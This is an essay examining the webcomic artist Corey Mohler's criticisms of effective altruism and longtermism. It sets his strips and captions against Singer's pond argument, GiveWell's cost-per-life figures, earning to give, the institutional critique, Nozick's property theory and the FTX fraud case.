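# Corey Mohler's criticism of effective altruism and longtermism in Existential Comics

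## Corey Mohler, his comic and the case for effective altruism

Corey Mohler is a software engineer in Portland, Oregon, who draws Existential Comics, a webcomic about philosophers. He also posts political jokes from the anti-capitalist left under the name existentialcoms. His targets include effective altruism, the idea and movement of using evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others and act on them. He also targets longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He has said little about either directly. Readers have to piece his case together from strips, notes and posts, some of which are much better evidence of his opinions than others.

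### The comic

Mohler majored in mathematics and has no academic background in philosophy. He learned about philosophers such as Sartre and Wittgenstein from podcasts, free lectures and the original books. In July 2014 he told the website Critical-Theory that he had wanted to write something and, after looking at what was popular online, decided he would have to add cartoons. He practised for about a year and a half before publishing the first strip in December 2013. He had planned mostly serious comics with a few jokes, but found the jokes easier and more fun. One humorous strip, "The Germans Play Monopoly", in which Karl Marx flips the board, drew almost a million visitors in one day and crashed his server.

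By December 2016, Mohler had published 161 strips featuring 121 philosophers, and the site was getting well over a million views a month. The Blog of the APA's *Existential Comics*, an interview by the philosopher Skye Cleary for the American Philosophical Association, gives both figures. He has continued the comic since. The magazine Philosophy Now ran Mohler's *Existential Comics* (2025) with a note that he draws a new strip each week. Philosophy Now's *Corey Mohler* page lists another strip, about Kant, in the June/July 2026 issue.

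A page takes Mohler around eight hours, and in 2016 he usually made two a week. He jots ideas on his phone and leaves them there for several weeks. He told Cleary that the premise of a joke is harder to find than the joke, because once he has a situation, he can plug in what each philosopher believed. He said this takes less learning than readers suppose, and described his knowledge of most subjects as "pretty shallow".

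### Strips, notes and posts

In Existential Comics' *Philosophical Discussion Group*, Jeremy Bentham asks whether it is acceptable to steal bread to feed a starving family. Marx answers that of course it is, and that the thief should also start a communist revolution "to abolish the system which forces some to starve". This line is not firm evidence of Mohler's own view, although a banner on the same page defines socialism as workers controlling their own lives. Mohler warns in his site's FAQ that the characters in his serious comics do not represent his views "per se", and the joke partly mocks Marx for having one answer to everything.

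Mohler puts a caption under each strip, often a second joke or a blunt comment in his own voice. Existential Comics' *John Stuart Mill* page, which collects the strips that feature Mill, has examples of both. In one caption, Mohler simply jokes that Mill had heat stroke while he wrote most of his major works. In another, for "Utilitarianism Party", he combines a joke with an opinion, calling maximal happiness "lame as shit". In the caption to "A Long Term Birthday Problem", he leaves the characters aside and criticizes effective altruists and longtermists by name.

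An explanatory note appears further down. Mohler told Becca Rothfeld, in *A Webcomic for Your Existential Angst* (2015), that explaining his jokes and introducing the philosophers made his comic a bit unusual, and his notes are mostly serious. In the note for Existential Comics' *The Bar Tab*, he introduces Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire effective altruism, as a man who encourages people to maximize the good they do when they give to charity, and he doesn't mock him. Occasionally the note is as long as an essay. Under Existential Comics' *The Horny Universe Theory*, he argues that people everywhere have too few children to replace themselves once they are comfortable and free to choose, and that intelligent aliens may have failed to fill the universe for the same reason.

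Mohler also writes short posts, three a day when Cleary spoke to him. In May 2018 he wrote that Elon Musk made all his money from government subsidies and contracts and by exaggerating production to pump up the stock, and compared Musk to the villain of *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's novel in praise of capitalism. The post got over 9,000 likes, as Middleton reported in *In May, A Portland Comic Creator Got In a Twitter Beef* (2018). Musk argued back about which carmakers get the most subsidies, then blocked him. In a post like that, Mohler gives his opinion in his own voice rather than through a character, but has no room to argue for it.

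### Why philosophers are funny

When Cleary asked which philosopher is the easiest to make fun of, Mohler chose David Hume. He said the ideal target has one or two clear ideas that fit in a sentence and become silly when taken seriously. A man who goes about his day believing that causation does not exist, for example, is funny in himself. Mohler said philosophers keep supplying such material because they start with common sense, follow their ideas to the logical extreme and "end up somewhere bizarre and absurd".

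Effective altruism suits this formula well. Its defenders begin with a child drowning in a pond, and a few steps later they are telling an idealistic graduate to consider a job in finance to earn money to donate. This is funny, but an argument can reach a conclusion far from common sense and be sound at every step, so anyone who mocks the conclusion still has to say where the reasoning went wrong.

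Mohler is closer to the movement's starting point than his jokes suggest. In the same interview he dismissed the meaning of life as a poor question and instead asked "what should we do?", which is the question effective altruists ask. His conversation with Rothfeld gives an early sign of where he would disagree with them. He worried that people who defend science by its benefits end up measuring everything by its effect, often its monetary effect. He gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider, saying the money could no doubt have been better spent elsewhere if tangible benefit had been the only aim, but he was content that physicists built it anyway. Although he was talking about curiosity rather than charity, few effective altruists would make that concession so calmly.

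### The child in the pond

Singer asks his students to imagine that, on their way to class, they pass a shallow pond and see a child drowning. They could easily wade in and save the child, but they would muddy their clothes and miss the class. The students unanimously say that they would have to help. Singer then asks whether it would matter if other people were walking past and doing nothing. The students say no, because other people's failure to help is no reason for them to do the same. He next asks whether it would matter if the child were in another country, but they could save the child just as surely, without much sacrifice or any danger to themselves. Virtually all of them agree that distance and nationality make no moral difference. Singer then tells them that they are already in that position, because aid agencies can save lives with the money the students spend on a shirt or a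 night out.

Singer had published the underlying argument in 1972, in an essay called "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Boesch, in *Ethics and Absolute Poverty*, gives a compact version, which comes apart into these steps:

1. Suffering and death from absolute poverty are very bad.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we are morally obliged to do so.
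3. Many of us can prevent some of that suffering and death by donating to effective aid agencies, and would give up only lattes, Netflix and the like.
4. So many of us are obliged to donate, and act wrongly if we do not.

Singer uses the pond example to win assent to step 2, which is far more demanding than it looks. Read literally, it requires people to keep giving until the next donation would mean sacrificing something as important as what it prevents. Singer replies that a radical conclusion may still be true. In 1972 he also offered a weaker principle, which requires us to give up only what is not morally significant. A good deal of ordinary spending would still be wrong under that principle.

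Other critics deny that a duty to save the child in the pond implies a duty to help people in distant countries. They think we owe the child help because she belongs to our community, and obligations grow out of relationships. Boesch counters with a button at the bottom of the pond that would save a toddler abroad. If you would ruin your clothes to press it, your sense of obligation does not depend on distance. The button does isolate distance, but it leaves out the fact that a donor is one of millions, facing millions in need, while you are the only person at the pond.

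The objection closest to Mohler's politics is that poverty has structural causes and we should fix those instead. Boesch imagines a playground beside the pond, so that toddlers keep falling in. He says we should campaign to move the playground, but pull the toddler out first. His argument is hard to dispute as long as the rescue doesn't use resources the campaign needs.

### What a life costs

Effective altruists have put most of their work into step 3, which is a claim about the world. The best-known result is the work of GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that save or improve lives the most per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists four programmes. The estimated average cost per life saved is $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination in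 northern Nigeria, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. These averages cover grants from 2022 to 2024, and GiveWell (2024) expects the cost of saving a life to rise over time.

A net costs only about $6, but saving a life costs $5,500 because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without one, and a donor has to pay for all the nets to save the child who would not. Singer's pond example therefore greatly understates the sacrifice, which is closer to the price of a used car than to that of a ruined shirt. For a well-paid professional, it may still fall short of "comparable moral importance", but the choice is harder than the pond example makes it feel.

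GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries in 2025 and estimates that the grants with reduced mortality as a main aim will save 86,000 lives. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that works with the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028, as Reid announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026). An anti-capitalist may object to how that money was made, but the children who sleep under the nets benefit regardless.

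### Pledging a tenth, and earning to give

Few people live by the strict form of Singer's principle, and the movement settled on a milder standard. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*, which began in 2009, is a public commitment to give at least a tenth of one's income until retirement to the organisations the giver believes can use it most effectively. It has 11,153 signatories in 118 countries. Only 22 people have taken the group's stricter pledge, to give away everything above a set allowance. Giving What We Can's *announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) puts total recorded giving at $500 million.

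The philosophers William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord have defended giving a tenth of one's income as a standard that hardly anyone in a rich country could call too demanding. According to Boesch's account of their evidence, giving that much would lower the average American's happiness by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. Americans typically give about 2%.

MacAskill also made the best-known case for earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. He set it out in a 2014 paper on career choice and in his book *Doing Good Better* (2015). If saving a life costs $4,500, a programmer who donates $45,000 a year would save ten people annually, and few aid workers could be confident of matching that. The argument also depends on who would otherwise take the job. If you turn down a job at a good charity, it hires the next candidate, who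 is probably almost as good, so by taking the job you add only the difference between the two of you. A bank would also hire someone else, but that person is unlikely to give away half the salary, so nearly all of your donation is a gain. A donor can also switch causes when the evidence changes, which a trained specialist cannot easily do.

MacAskill extended the point about replacement to morally controversial careers, arguing that somebody else would do the work anyway. This is the part a socialist is most likely to find outrageous. But in 2015 he wrote for 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, that only a small proportion of people should earn to give for the long term. He wrote this seven years before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous person to earn to give.

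### From distance to time

Singer's students agreed that how far away a person is makes no moral difference, and longtermists think the same about how far in the future a person lives. MacAskill bases longtermism on three premises in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

MacAskill argues that future people matter morally. Suppose a hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail and leaves the shards, and a child later cuts herself. He sees no reason to care less if the child is cut in a hundred years instead of next week, even though she has not yet been born.

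There could be very many future people. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, and human beings have used up perhaps 300,000, so most of the people who will ever live may still be to come. Some estimates are far higher. Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, has discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives. Mohler's note on birth rates is relevant to this premise, although he did not write it about longtermism. If free and comfortable people go on having too few children, the large numbers become less likely, but they remain possible, which is all the premise requires.

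We can affect how future people's lives go, or whether they live at all. Longtermists mostly have in mind existential risks, such as an engineered pandemic or advanced AI, that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The view is most open to objection here, since a person can care about the year 3000 and still doubt that anyone alive knows how to improve it.

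MacAskill concludes from the three premises that the long-term future is one of several key priorities. He and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have also defended a strong version of this view, in which the long-term future is the most important consideration in some of the major decisions we face.

### Do effective altruists have to be utilitarians?

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that we should do whatever produces the greatest total happiness. Mohler explains it fairly in the note to Existential Comics' *Utilitarianism Party*, where he lists Singer alongside Bentham and Mill as its proponents and includes an objection from Dostoyevsky. Effective altruists resemble utilitarians in that they count a stranger's welfare as equal to a neighbour's and prefer saving ten people to saving one.

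A utilitarian, though, also has to accept that happiness is the only thing that matters in the end, that no act is off limits if it produces a higher total, and that nobody may stop giving while another dollar would do more good elsewhere. In a 2019 paper on the definition of effective altruism, MacAskill denied that its supporters are bound to any of this. He defines the project as finding out how to do the most good with whatever resources people choose to devote to it, and he leaves open how much they must devote. A Kantian who believes in a duty to help others, and in strict limits on how one may treat them, can still want to know which charity works. The pledge itself is not very utilitarian, since it lets people stop after giving a flat tenth.

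When Mohler calls maximal happiness lame, someone who gives a tenth of their income to malaria nets and spends the rest on concerts can laugh along. A longtermist can't do so as easily, because the number of future people matters only to someone willing to add up lives.

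## What Mohler holds against effective altruists

Mohler's most direct statement on the subject is the one-sentence caption to "A Long Term Birthday Problem", an Existential Comics strip that features John Stuart Mill. He calls it an "incredible coincidence" that "these effective altruist/longtermism dorks" are always rich white guys who live "on the backs of the poorest and most exploited by the system". He then says they have discovered that the best thing for the world and the whole future of the human race is to "continue as is but give like 12 ...".

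The strip is undated, but Existential Comics reached its tenth anniversary 39 strips later, in December 2023. At one strip a week, that dates the caption to about March 2023. MacAskill's book on longtermism had come out the previous summer and FTX had collapsed four months before, but Mohler mentions neither. A web search found no post by him about MacAskill, Bankman-Fried or FTX, and no direct reply to him about effective altruism, although it would miss much of X, Reddit and Bluesky. The closest result was a remark by the blogger Greenhalgh (2022), who recommended Mohler's "Brave Sir Bentham, Utilitarian Knight" a few weeks after FTX collapsed. Greenhalgh wrote that the only thing better than a critique of utilitarianism is one in the form of a comic, but did not mention FTX.

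### One sentence, four claims

The part about rich white guys is a claim about who effective altruists are, and the word "always" makes it false, since Cari Tuna, one of the movement's biggest donors, is a woman. But Mohler was exaggerating for a joke, and surveys are a better test of the milder claim that effective altruists are mostly white, male and well off.

More depends on the economic claim that effective altruists live off exploited people. There isn't much to mock if it is false, because an effective altruist is then a well-paid person who gives away more than most. But if it is true, the donor looks more like someone who takes other people's money and gives a tenth of it to the poor.

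Mohler uses "coincidence" sarcastically. He suspects that effective altruists believe what they do because it lets them keep their jobs and most of their money. If he is right, that is a good reason to recheck their reasoning, though their beliefs could still be true.

The last claim is about what effective altruists recommend. The usual pledge is at least a tenth of income, so 12% is close enough for a joke. Mohler combines the complaint that 12% is too little with the complaint that charity is the wrong remedy at any percentage. Singer would agree with the first, since his principle requires people to give far more. The second seems to be Mohler's real view. In the banner that Existential Comics has carried, he writes that socialism "isn't taxing rich people, or welfare", and that you don't mix it with capitalism. On that view, neither a 90% tax nor a 90% pledge would be the right remedy.

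"Continue as is" is an odd description of longtermists. They think humanity runs a serious risk of destroying itself on its present course, and they want governments and laboratories to change a good deal. But they mostly don't address who owns the companies, which is what a socialist most wants to change.

Mohler does not claim that malaria nets fail to save children or that donors should keep their money. In a note to Existential Comics' *The Problems of Philosophers*, he writes that it is "obviously a better act" to help starving children than to please one person a little. He may only be summarizing Singer there, but he does not undercut the sentence with a joke.

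### The monster that bought all the land

In the caption, Mohler asserts without argument that comfortable people live off exploited ones. His best argument for a similar claim is in the long note to Existential Comics' *A Dialogue on Freedom*, which is about the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick and does not mention effective altruism.

Nozick invented the "utility monster", which gets far more happiness out of anything than a human being would, as an objection to utilitarianism. Mohler explains the idea in the note to Existential Comics' *In which Peter Singer investigates a basement flood*. If the monster would enjoy a piece of cake a thousand times as much as anyone else, giving it the cake produces the greatest total happiness. The same applies to everything else we have, so a utilitarian must give the monster all of it. The monster in Singer's basement is a pun on household utilities,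 and it gets great pleasure from destroying pipes. In the caption, Mohler assures readers that he has done the math and that his pleasure in writing the joke outweighs their suffering.

In *A Dialogue on Freedom*, Mohler uses Nozick's utility monster against Nozick himself. Nozick thought a society of free exchange was safe from such creatures. On his view, wealth is just if its owner acquired it fairly, however unequal the result, and the state should not interfere with exchanges that both sides agreed to, even by setting a minimum wage. He thought nobody could hoard the freedom to make contracts, because one person's freedom does not use up another's.

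Mohler replies that Nozick's freedom is largely the freedom to own things, which are in limited supply. He imagines a monster that lives forever and wants nothing but land. Without threatening anyone, it buys from willing sellers until it owns all the land on earth. Everyone else must then accept whatever rules it makes or starve. Mohler argues that by Nozick's standard the monster owns the land justly and its tenants are free, though most people would say the tenants had lost their freedom.

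He then asks why we accept the same thing on a smaller scale. Millions of people are born without property and have to obey a landlord or a boss to live. Mohler grants that a single landlord or employer has "far greater leverage, not infinite leverage", because landlords and employers must compete with one another. But he thinks property owners as a class are in the monster's position. Together they own everything, and people with no property cannot survive without using theirs. The owners will use that power to advance any interests they share.

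Nozick had anticipated the monster. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he accepted a limit on property that he adapted from John Locke. Roughly, nobody may acquire so much of something that other people end up worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use. He says, for example, that no one may buy up all the drinkable water in the world. The monster would break this rule well before it owned everything, so Mohler is wrong to say that Nozick would have to approve of it. Still, once Nozick admits that owning everything is unjust because of what it does to everyone else, it is fair to ask how much one owner may have. Nozick thought that real market economies stay well within the limit, but Mohler clearly disagrees.

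The step from one owner to a whole class is the weakest part of the argument. A class has the monster's leverage only if its members act together, and landlords who compete for tenants lose some of it each time they undercut each other. Mohler allows for this when he writes "so far as they have common interests". Owners do share some interests, such as weak unions and low taxes on property, but he offers no evidence of how far their interests coincide. The owners also do not "quite literally own everything" as a separate class, since many workers have a house or a pension.

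Mohler makes a cruder version of the joke in Existential Comics' *The Dread Pirate Robert Nozick*, where the pirate protests that he worked hard writing up the contracts under which he claims to own the world. Nozick could easily reply that a fortune must have an honest history, and a pirate's doesn't. The land-buying monster is harder to dismiss because it never stole anything.

### If the monster took the pledge

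Mohler does not apply any of this to effective altruists, but the connection is easy to infer. If the monster signed the giving pledge, it would give a tenth of its rents each year to whichever tenants it could help most cheaply. Children who would have died would live, and no sensible tenant would refuse the money. But if the monster said that careful study had shown this was the best thing it could do for its tenants, they would laugh, because it could give them the land. It would also still decide who gets help and what kind, so the tenants would depend on it for help as well as for land.

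This is probably the thought behind "continue as is". It requires a premise Mohler does not state, that people who profit from an unjust arrangement have a duty to its victims to end it, and cannot fulfil that duty by giving them a share of the profits. Many people who reject his politics would accept that premise if the arrangement were slavery.

The argument against the monster is harder to apply to an actual donor. The monster can free its tenants by signing over the deeds, but a programmer who quits her job in protest at capitalism frees nobody. She may not even be an owner in the terms of Mohler's own note. He wrote about effective altruists' "paychecks", and people who live on a paycheck have to please a boss, however comfortable they are. A large portfolio of shares would put her partly on the owners' side. Mohler is a software engineer, and many effective altruists donate from jobs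 like his. The argument fits a billionaire like Dustin Moskovitz, who got rich by owning part of Facebook, much better than it fits most of the eleven thousand people who have signed the pledge.

It is also unclear whether donors live off the people they help. A family in northern Nigeria that grows its own food may never have worked for, rented from or sold anything to anyone connected with a donor in San Francisco. The economist Joan Robinson, herself well to the left, remarked that being exploited by capitalists is far less miserable than not being exploited at all. A socialist can answer that colonial rule and unfair terms of trade made such places poor. That may be right, but Mohler does not make this historical argument in the caption or the note.

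### Utilitarians who did the sums

Mohler had been making jokes about utilitarians for years before he wrote the caption, and the jokes show what he dislikes in this way of thinking, apart from its politics. He makes fun of the way utilitarians add up happiness. He doesn't object to their most generous idea, and when he explains Mill, he says without mockery that everybody's happiness counts equally and so everybody should have as good a life as we can arrange.

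In the note to Existential Comics' *The Last Chance at Happiness, with Jeremy Bentham*, Mohler starts from a standard objection, that a utilitarian ought to kill a healthy person whose organs would save five others. He thinks the objection works without five people to save. If a happy person adds more to total happiness than a sad one, a utilitarian should kill one sad person to save one happy person. He concludes that utilitarianism sounds great when people first hear about it, but nobody wants to live in a world where people believe it.

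Utilitarians can reply that if everyone would be miserable in a world of convinced utilitarians, a utilitarian should want people to believe something else, such as that doctors must never kill their patients. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, accepted a similar view. Many critics find this answer worse than the problem, because it allows a few people who know the truth to keep it from everyone else.

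Mohler had already joked about rule by such people in "Utilitarian Dictator", which puts Bentham in charge. The caption suggests probably banning any philosophers who disagree, since "we already have it figured out". He made much the same joke when he later wrote that effective altruists have "discovered what is best for the world". In both captions, a small group has worked out the answer for everyone, and nobody else gets a say. Mill is an awkward target for this joke, since he was a utilitarian who argued in *On Liberty* that nobody has it all figured out and that we need people who disagree.

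In Existential Comics' *The Utilitarian Calculator*, Mohler pairs Singer with David Benatar, best known for arguing that it is better never to have been born. The caption's answer to the question of what to do with a time machine is to go back and kill the first fish that stepped onto land. Mohler calls Benatar a "super-villain version of Peter Singer". According to Mohler, both men want to maximize pleasure and minimize suffering, but Benatar gets a negative total and concludes that humanity should stop having children.

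Benatar's own argument is slightly different, because it relies on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He says the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. Singer does not have to accept that, and people can accept it without being utilitarians. The joke is still awkward for longtermists, who want humanity to survive partly because so many people could live in the future. The number of future lives is a reason to hope for survival only if those lives would be good on balance. If they would be bad, it is a reason to prevent them, as killing the fish would.

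Below the punchline, Mohler asks readers for a few dollars towards his father's emergency surgery, joking that this would help a ton with total happiness on Earth. The request itself is serious. Nobody would have singled out his father by utilitarian calculation from everyone who needed an operation.

The complaint about 12% is surprising after these strips. Mohler's utilitarians would harvest organs and ban their critics to increase total utility, while his effective altruists go to work and give away about an eighth of their pay. It is hard to accuse the same people of being both fanatical and too comfortable. The two complaints fit together better if he objects to something the utility monster and the land-buying monster share. Each ends up with everything under a rule that looks reasonable one step at a time, and the people who believe in the rule approve the result without asking anyone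 at the bottom. This is an interpretation of his work as a whole, and he does not say it in any one strip.

Mohler doesn't offer pure solidarity as the alternative. In his note to *Desert Philosophy*, he retells a story that impressed the French philosopher Simone Weil. When Alexander the Great's army ran out of water while crossing a desert, he poured his own flask into the sand to show his men that he shared their hardship. Weil similarly refused to heat her home because other people had to live without heat. An effective altruist would ask why Alexander didn't give the flask to the thirstiest soldier. Mohler would understand the question, since he writes that Weil's sacrifices were useless to anyone else, though she believed she needed them to live an authentic life.

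### Marx flips the table

Mohler is just as hard on useless gestures from his own side. In "Philosophical Discussion Group", Philippa Foot asks Marx about a trolley that will kill five people unless he diverts it to kill one. Marx says he would have a revolution to abolish the system in which people must die for the trolley company's profit. When Judith Jarvis Thomson begins, "What if a master violinist", he interrupts to propose a revolution to prevent the rest of her sentence. She tells him he cannot give that answer to everything, so he flips the table. Thomson points out that nothing has changed except that the table is upside down, and Marx replies that it is now the People's table. In the caption, Trotsky barges in to flip it again.

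Thomson has the better argument here. Much like her, effective altruists would ask a revolutionary what would be different afterwards, and for whom. But Marx has a point too. Whoever invents a trolley case decides in advance that there are only two options. In real life it is often sensible to ask who runs the trolleys and why the brakes keep failing, though less so when a trolley is already rolling towards five people.

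Mohler offers little in reply to Thomson. At the end of his note on Nozick, he asks what real freedom would look like but calls the question "beyond the scope of this essay". When the entertainment site Bored Panda collected his posts about capitalism, one commenter agreed that it exploits workers but asked what the solution was. Without one, the commenter wrote, exploited people can only go on agreeing with each other that they are exploited.

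## Giving money or changing the economic system

With "continue as is," Mohler briefly makes a charge, usually called the institutional critique, that academic philosophers have argued at length. They say that effective altruists relieve suffering through individual donations without trying to change the institutions that cause it. Mohler does not cite these philosophers or make their arguments.

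### The institutional critique

Amia Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, complains that he proposes remedies for global poverty without examining its causes. He passes over debt, war, imperialism, the terms of international trade and the exploitation of labour, and uses the word "oppression" once. She concludes that effective altruism "leaves everything just as it is", and suspects that this comforts people who benefit from the status quo. Still, the book influenced her, and halfway through it she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Uganda and Kenya.

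In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Alice Crary blames effective altruism's method. Effective altruists try to measure wellbeing from a detached point of view so that they can compare gains across countries and even species. Crary argues that nobody can recognise systematic injustice from that point of view, because to see what is wrong with an institution you have to know its history and what it does for the people who run it. She adds that big donors take over whole areas of public life undemocratically and draw money away from movements that might change the system.

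Whether effective altruism diverts money and people from efforts to change the economic system depends on where they would have gone otherwise. Dustin Moskovitz was never likely to give his billions to a tenants' union, but a gifted graduate who goes to work for a charity evaluator might well have joined one. The criticism is therefore more plausible about people than about money.

### Would an effective altruist pay for a revolution?

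Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, gave the best-known answer in "The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism". He argues that if a campaign to change an institution would do more good than buying mosquito nets, effective altruists should fund it, and so they agree with the critic. If it would do less good, he argues, the critic is asking donors to put reform first even though more people will suffer as a result, and has to explain why.

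Srinivasan had already conceded much of this when she wrote that effective altruism might turn out to support anti-capitalist revolution, and that people could earn to give for radical causes. Friedrich Engels did so by working at a mill in Manchester to support Marx while Marx wrote *Capital*.

Crary says the answer "falls flat", because people who reason in the detached way will never see the injustices that a movement is fighting. That is too strong, because someone can learn from historians and tenants how an institution hurts people, and then ask which campaign against it is most likely to succeed. Some effective altruists have tried this. Zachary Robinson, now chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, once ran the criminal justice reform programme at Coefficient Giving. But the grantmaker spun that programme off in 2021, after deciding that GiveWell's charities did more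 good per dollar.

Berkey also argues from urgency, as Boesch does with the playground beside the pond. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, illustrates his point with a battlefield doctor, who should surely treat a wounded soldier and not just protest against the war. This is a good reply to anyone who would stop buying nets until after the revolution, but Mohler has never proposed that. A critic could answer that an army with good doctors can fight for longer. Nobody has shown that malaria nets help sustain capitalism in a comparable way, and donors who withheld them on a guess would owe the children an explanation.

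As an alternative to effective altruism, *Defective Altruism* (2022), an article in the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, argues that "Socialism is the most effective altruism." Taken literally, that is a claim about results, so it is fair to ask what a donor should fund and how likely it is to work. At $4,500 a life, a million dollars given to GiveWell's charities saves about 220 people. A political campaign that costs the same would save 300 people on average if it had a 1% chance of winning a reform that saves 30,000, but only three if the chance were one in ten thousand. Hardly anyone could tell in advance which of those chances a campaign had.

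### What donors can count

Srinivasan's best argument starts from that difficulty. She describes how MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into electoral politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become an MP. He combined those odds with an estimate of the resources an average MP controls, and valued her candidacy at £8 million. He could do this only because there was a record of earlier students like her. A would-be revolutionary has no such record, and would have to estimate the value and probability of a society that nobody has seen.

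The more a project would change, the harder it is to estimate its value, so a careful donor ends up favouring small projects with known results. This can happen even if the donor dislikes capitalism.

Coefficient Giving's explanation of a recent funding decision supports her point. In July 2026 it raised that year's funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It explained in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that direct delivery of health programmes scales more readily than the advocacy and scientific research it funds elsewhere, and that GiveWell's work has stronger feedback loops than many other areas. These reasons are sensible, but they also mean that advocacy will tend to lose funding to direct delivery whenever a funder has a lot of money to spend quickly.

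A second difficulty is that donors can each make the best choice available to them and still do less good as a group than they could have. Imagine a hundred donors who can each save one life a year by buying nets. If all hundred paid for a campaign instead, they would win a law that saves a thousand lives, but ninety-nine donors would not be enough. As long as the others are buying nets, each donor does best to buy nets too, so together they save a hundred people when they could have saved a thousand. The philosopher Alexander Dietz based a version of the institutional critique on this kind of problem. It affects small donors more than Coefficient Giving, which could pay for the whole campaign itself.

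Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, considers Dietz's version of the objection less promising than it looks and criticizes effective altruism's working methods instead of its principles. He questions the assumptions that each extra dollar for a cause does less good than the last, and that some opportunities are low-hanging fruit, which a donor should pick first. These assumptions suit mosquito nets but suit politics badly, because a petition with nine-tenths of the signatures it needs may achieve nothing until it gets the rest. Someone who looks only for the best use of the next dollar will therefore usually pass over a political movement that is only partly built.

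This seems to me the point at which Berkey's dilemma stops helping.

Effective altruism permits systemic change in principle, but its methods tend to steer donors away from it. It assumes that donors can find out which option does more good, but their tools are much better at identifying the good done by giving money than the good done by changing the economic system.

Effective altruists do want some rules to change. The US Department of War posted that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) attributes this hostility to effective altruists' work on AI safety. They may leave ownership alone, but they would hardly annoy a government so much if they wanted to leave everything as it is.

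### One trader's donations

Suppose a trader earns $400,000 a year and gives away half. By GiveWell's figures, saving a life costs $3,500 to $5,500, so her $200,000 would save between 36 and 57 people a year. If she gave only the usual tenth, she would save between 7 and 11.

In MacAskill's older calculation, as Srinivasan reports it, a financier gives $50,000 a year for 40 years and saves around 580 people at $3,400 each. At today's cost of saving a life with nets, the same $2 million would save about 360. Singer's figures provide a rough check, with $1.4 billion in donations expected to save 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 each. At any of these prices, the financier would save hundreds of lives, which is an impressive result.

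The calculation leaves out the effects of the trader's own work. MacAskill once defended this omission by arguing that someone else would take the job anyway, and he compared the philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who supplied munitions to the Nazis to save 1,200 Jews. By 2015 he had backed away from this argument, since a person who goes into banking probably does add to the number of bankers. Srinivasan reports that he no longer recommended jobs that he thought caused direct harm, such as those that create risks for unsuspecting taxpayers. 80,000 Hours still recommended quantitative trading at hedge funds.

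To include the harm, suppose the trader's work costs other people $1 million a year, and half of that loss would have happened without her, so she adds $500,000. If the people losing money are as poor as the families who get the nets, her $200,000 in donations falls far short of making up for it. But if they are comfortable savers, her donations do more good than her work does harm. MacAskill estimates that money does about a hundred times as much good in a poor country as in a rich one. By that estimate, the savers' $500,000 loss matters only as much as $5,000 of her donations.

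Anyone who relied on that calculation alone would conclude that it is fine to take money from the well-off, even by fraud, and give a small part of it to the poor. Earning to give therefore needs an independent rule against harmful means. If Mohler is right that comfortable people live off exploited ones, the problem extends to ordinary well-paid work, because some of the people it harms are poor.

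### Sam Bankman-Fried

In 2012 MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, to earn to give. Bankman-Fried became a quantitative trader, then founded the trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX. Forbes estimated his fortune at more than $20 billion at its peak, and he had promised to give nearly all of it away. MacAskill advised FTX's charitable Future Fund. According to Crary, the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill also advised.

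FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). The judges wrote that he had assured customers their money was safe while he spent it on real estate, political contributions and investments.

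On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the court held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. The trial court has also refused him a new trial. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week he lost the appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

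Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, holds that effective altruism "produced" Bankman-Fried. There is evidence that he took its reasoning seriously. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fit into that framework. Under the hundredfold rule, the $8 billion his customers lost would matter no more than $80 million in gifts to the very poor.

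MacAskill's defenders can point out that he had warned in *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before FTX collapsed, that calculations which justify harm by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice. By then he had also long recommended earning to give to only a few people. Thousands of people heard the same advice as Bankman-Fried and did not steal, and moral philosophy played no part in the frauds of other cryptocurrency founders.

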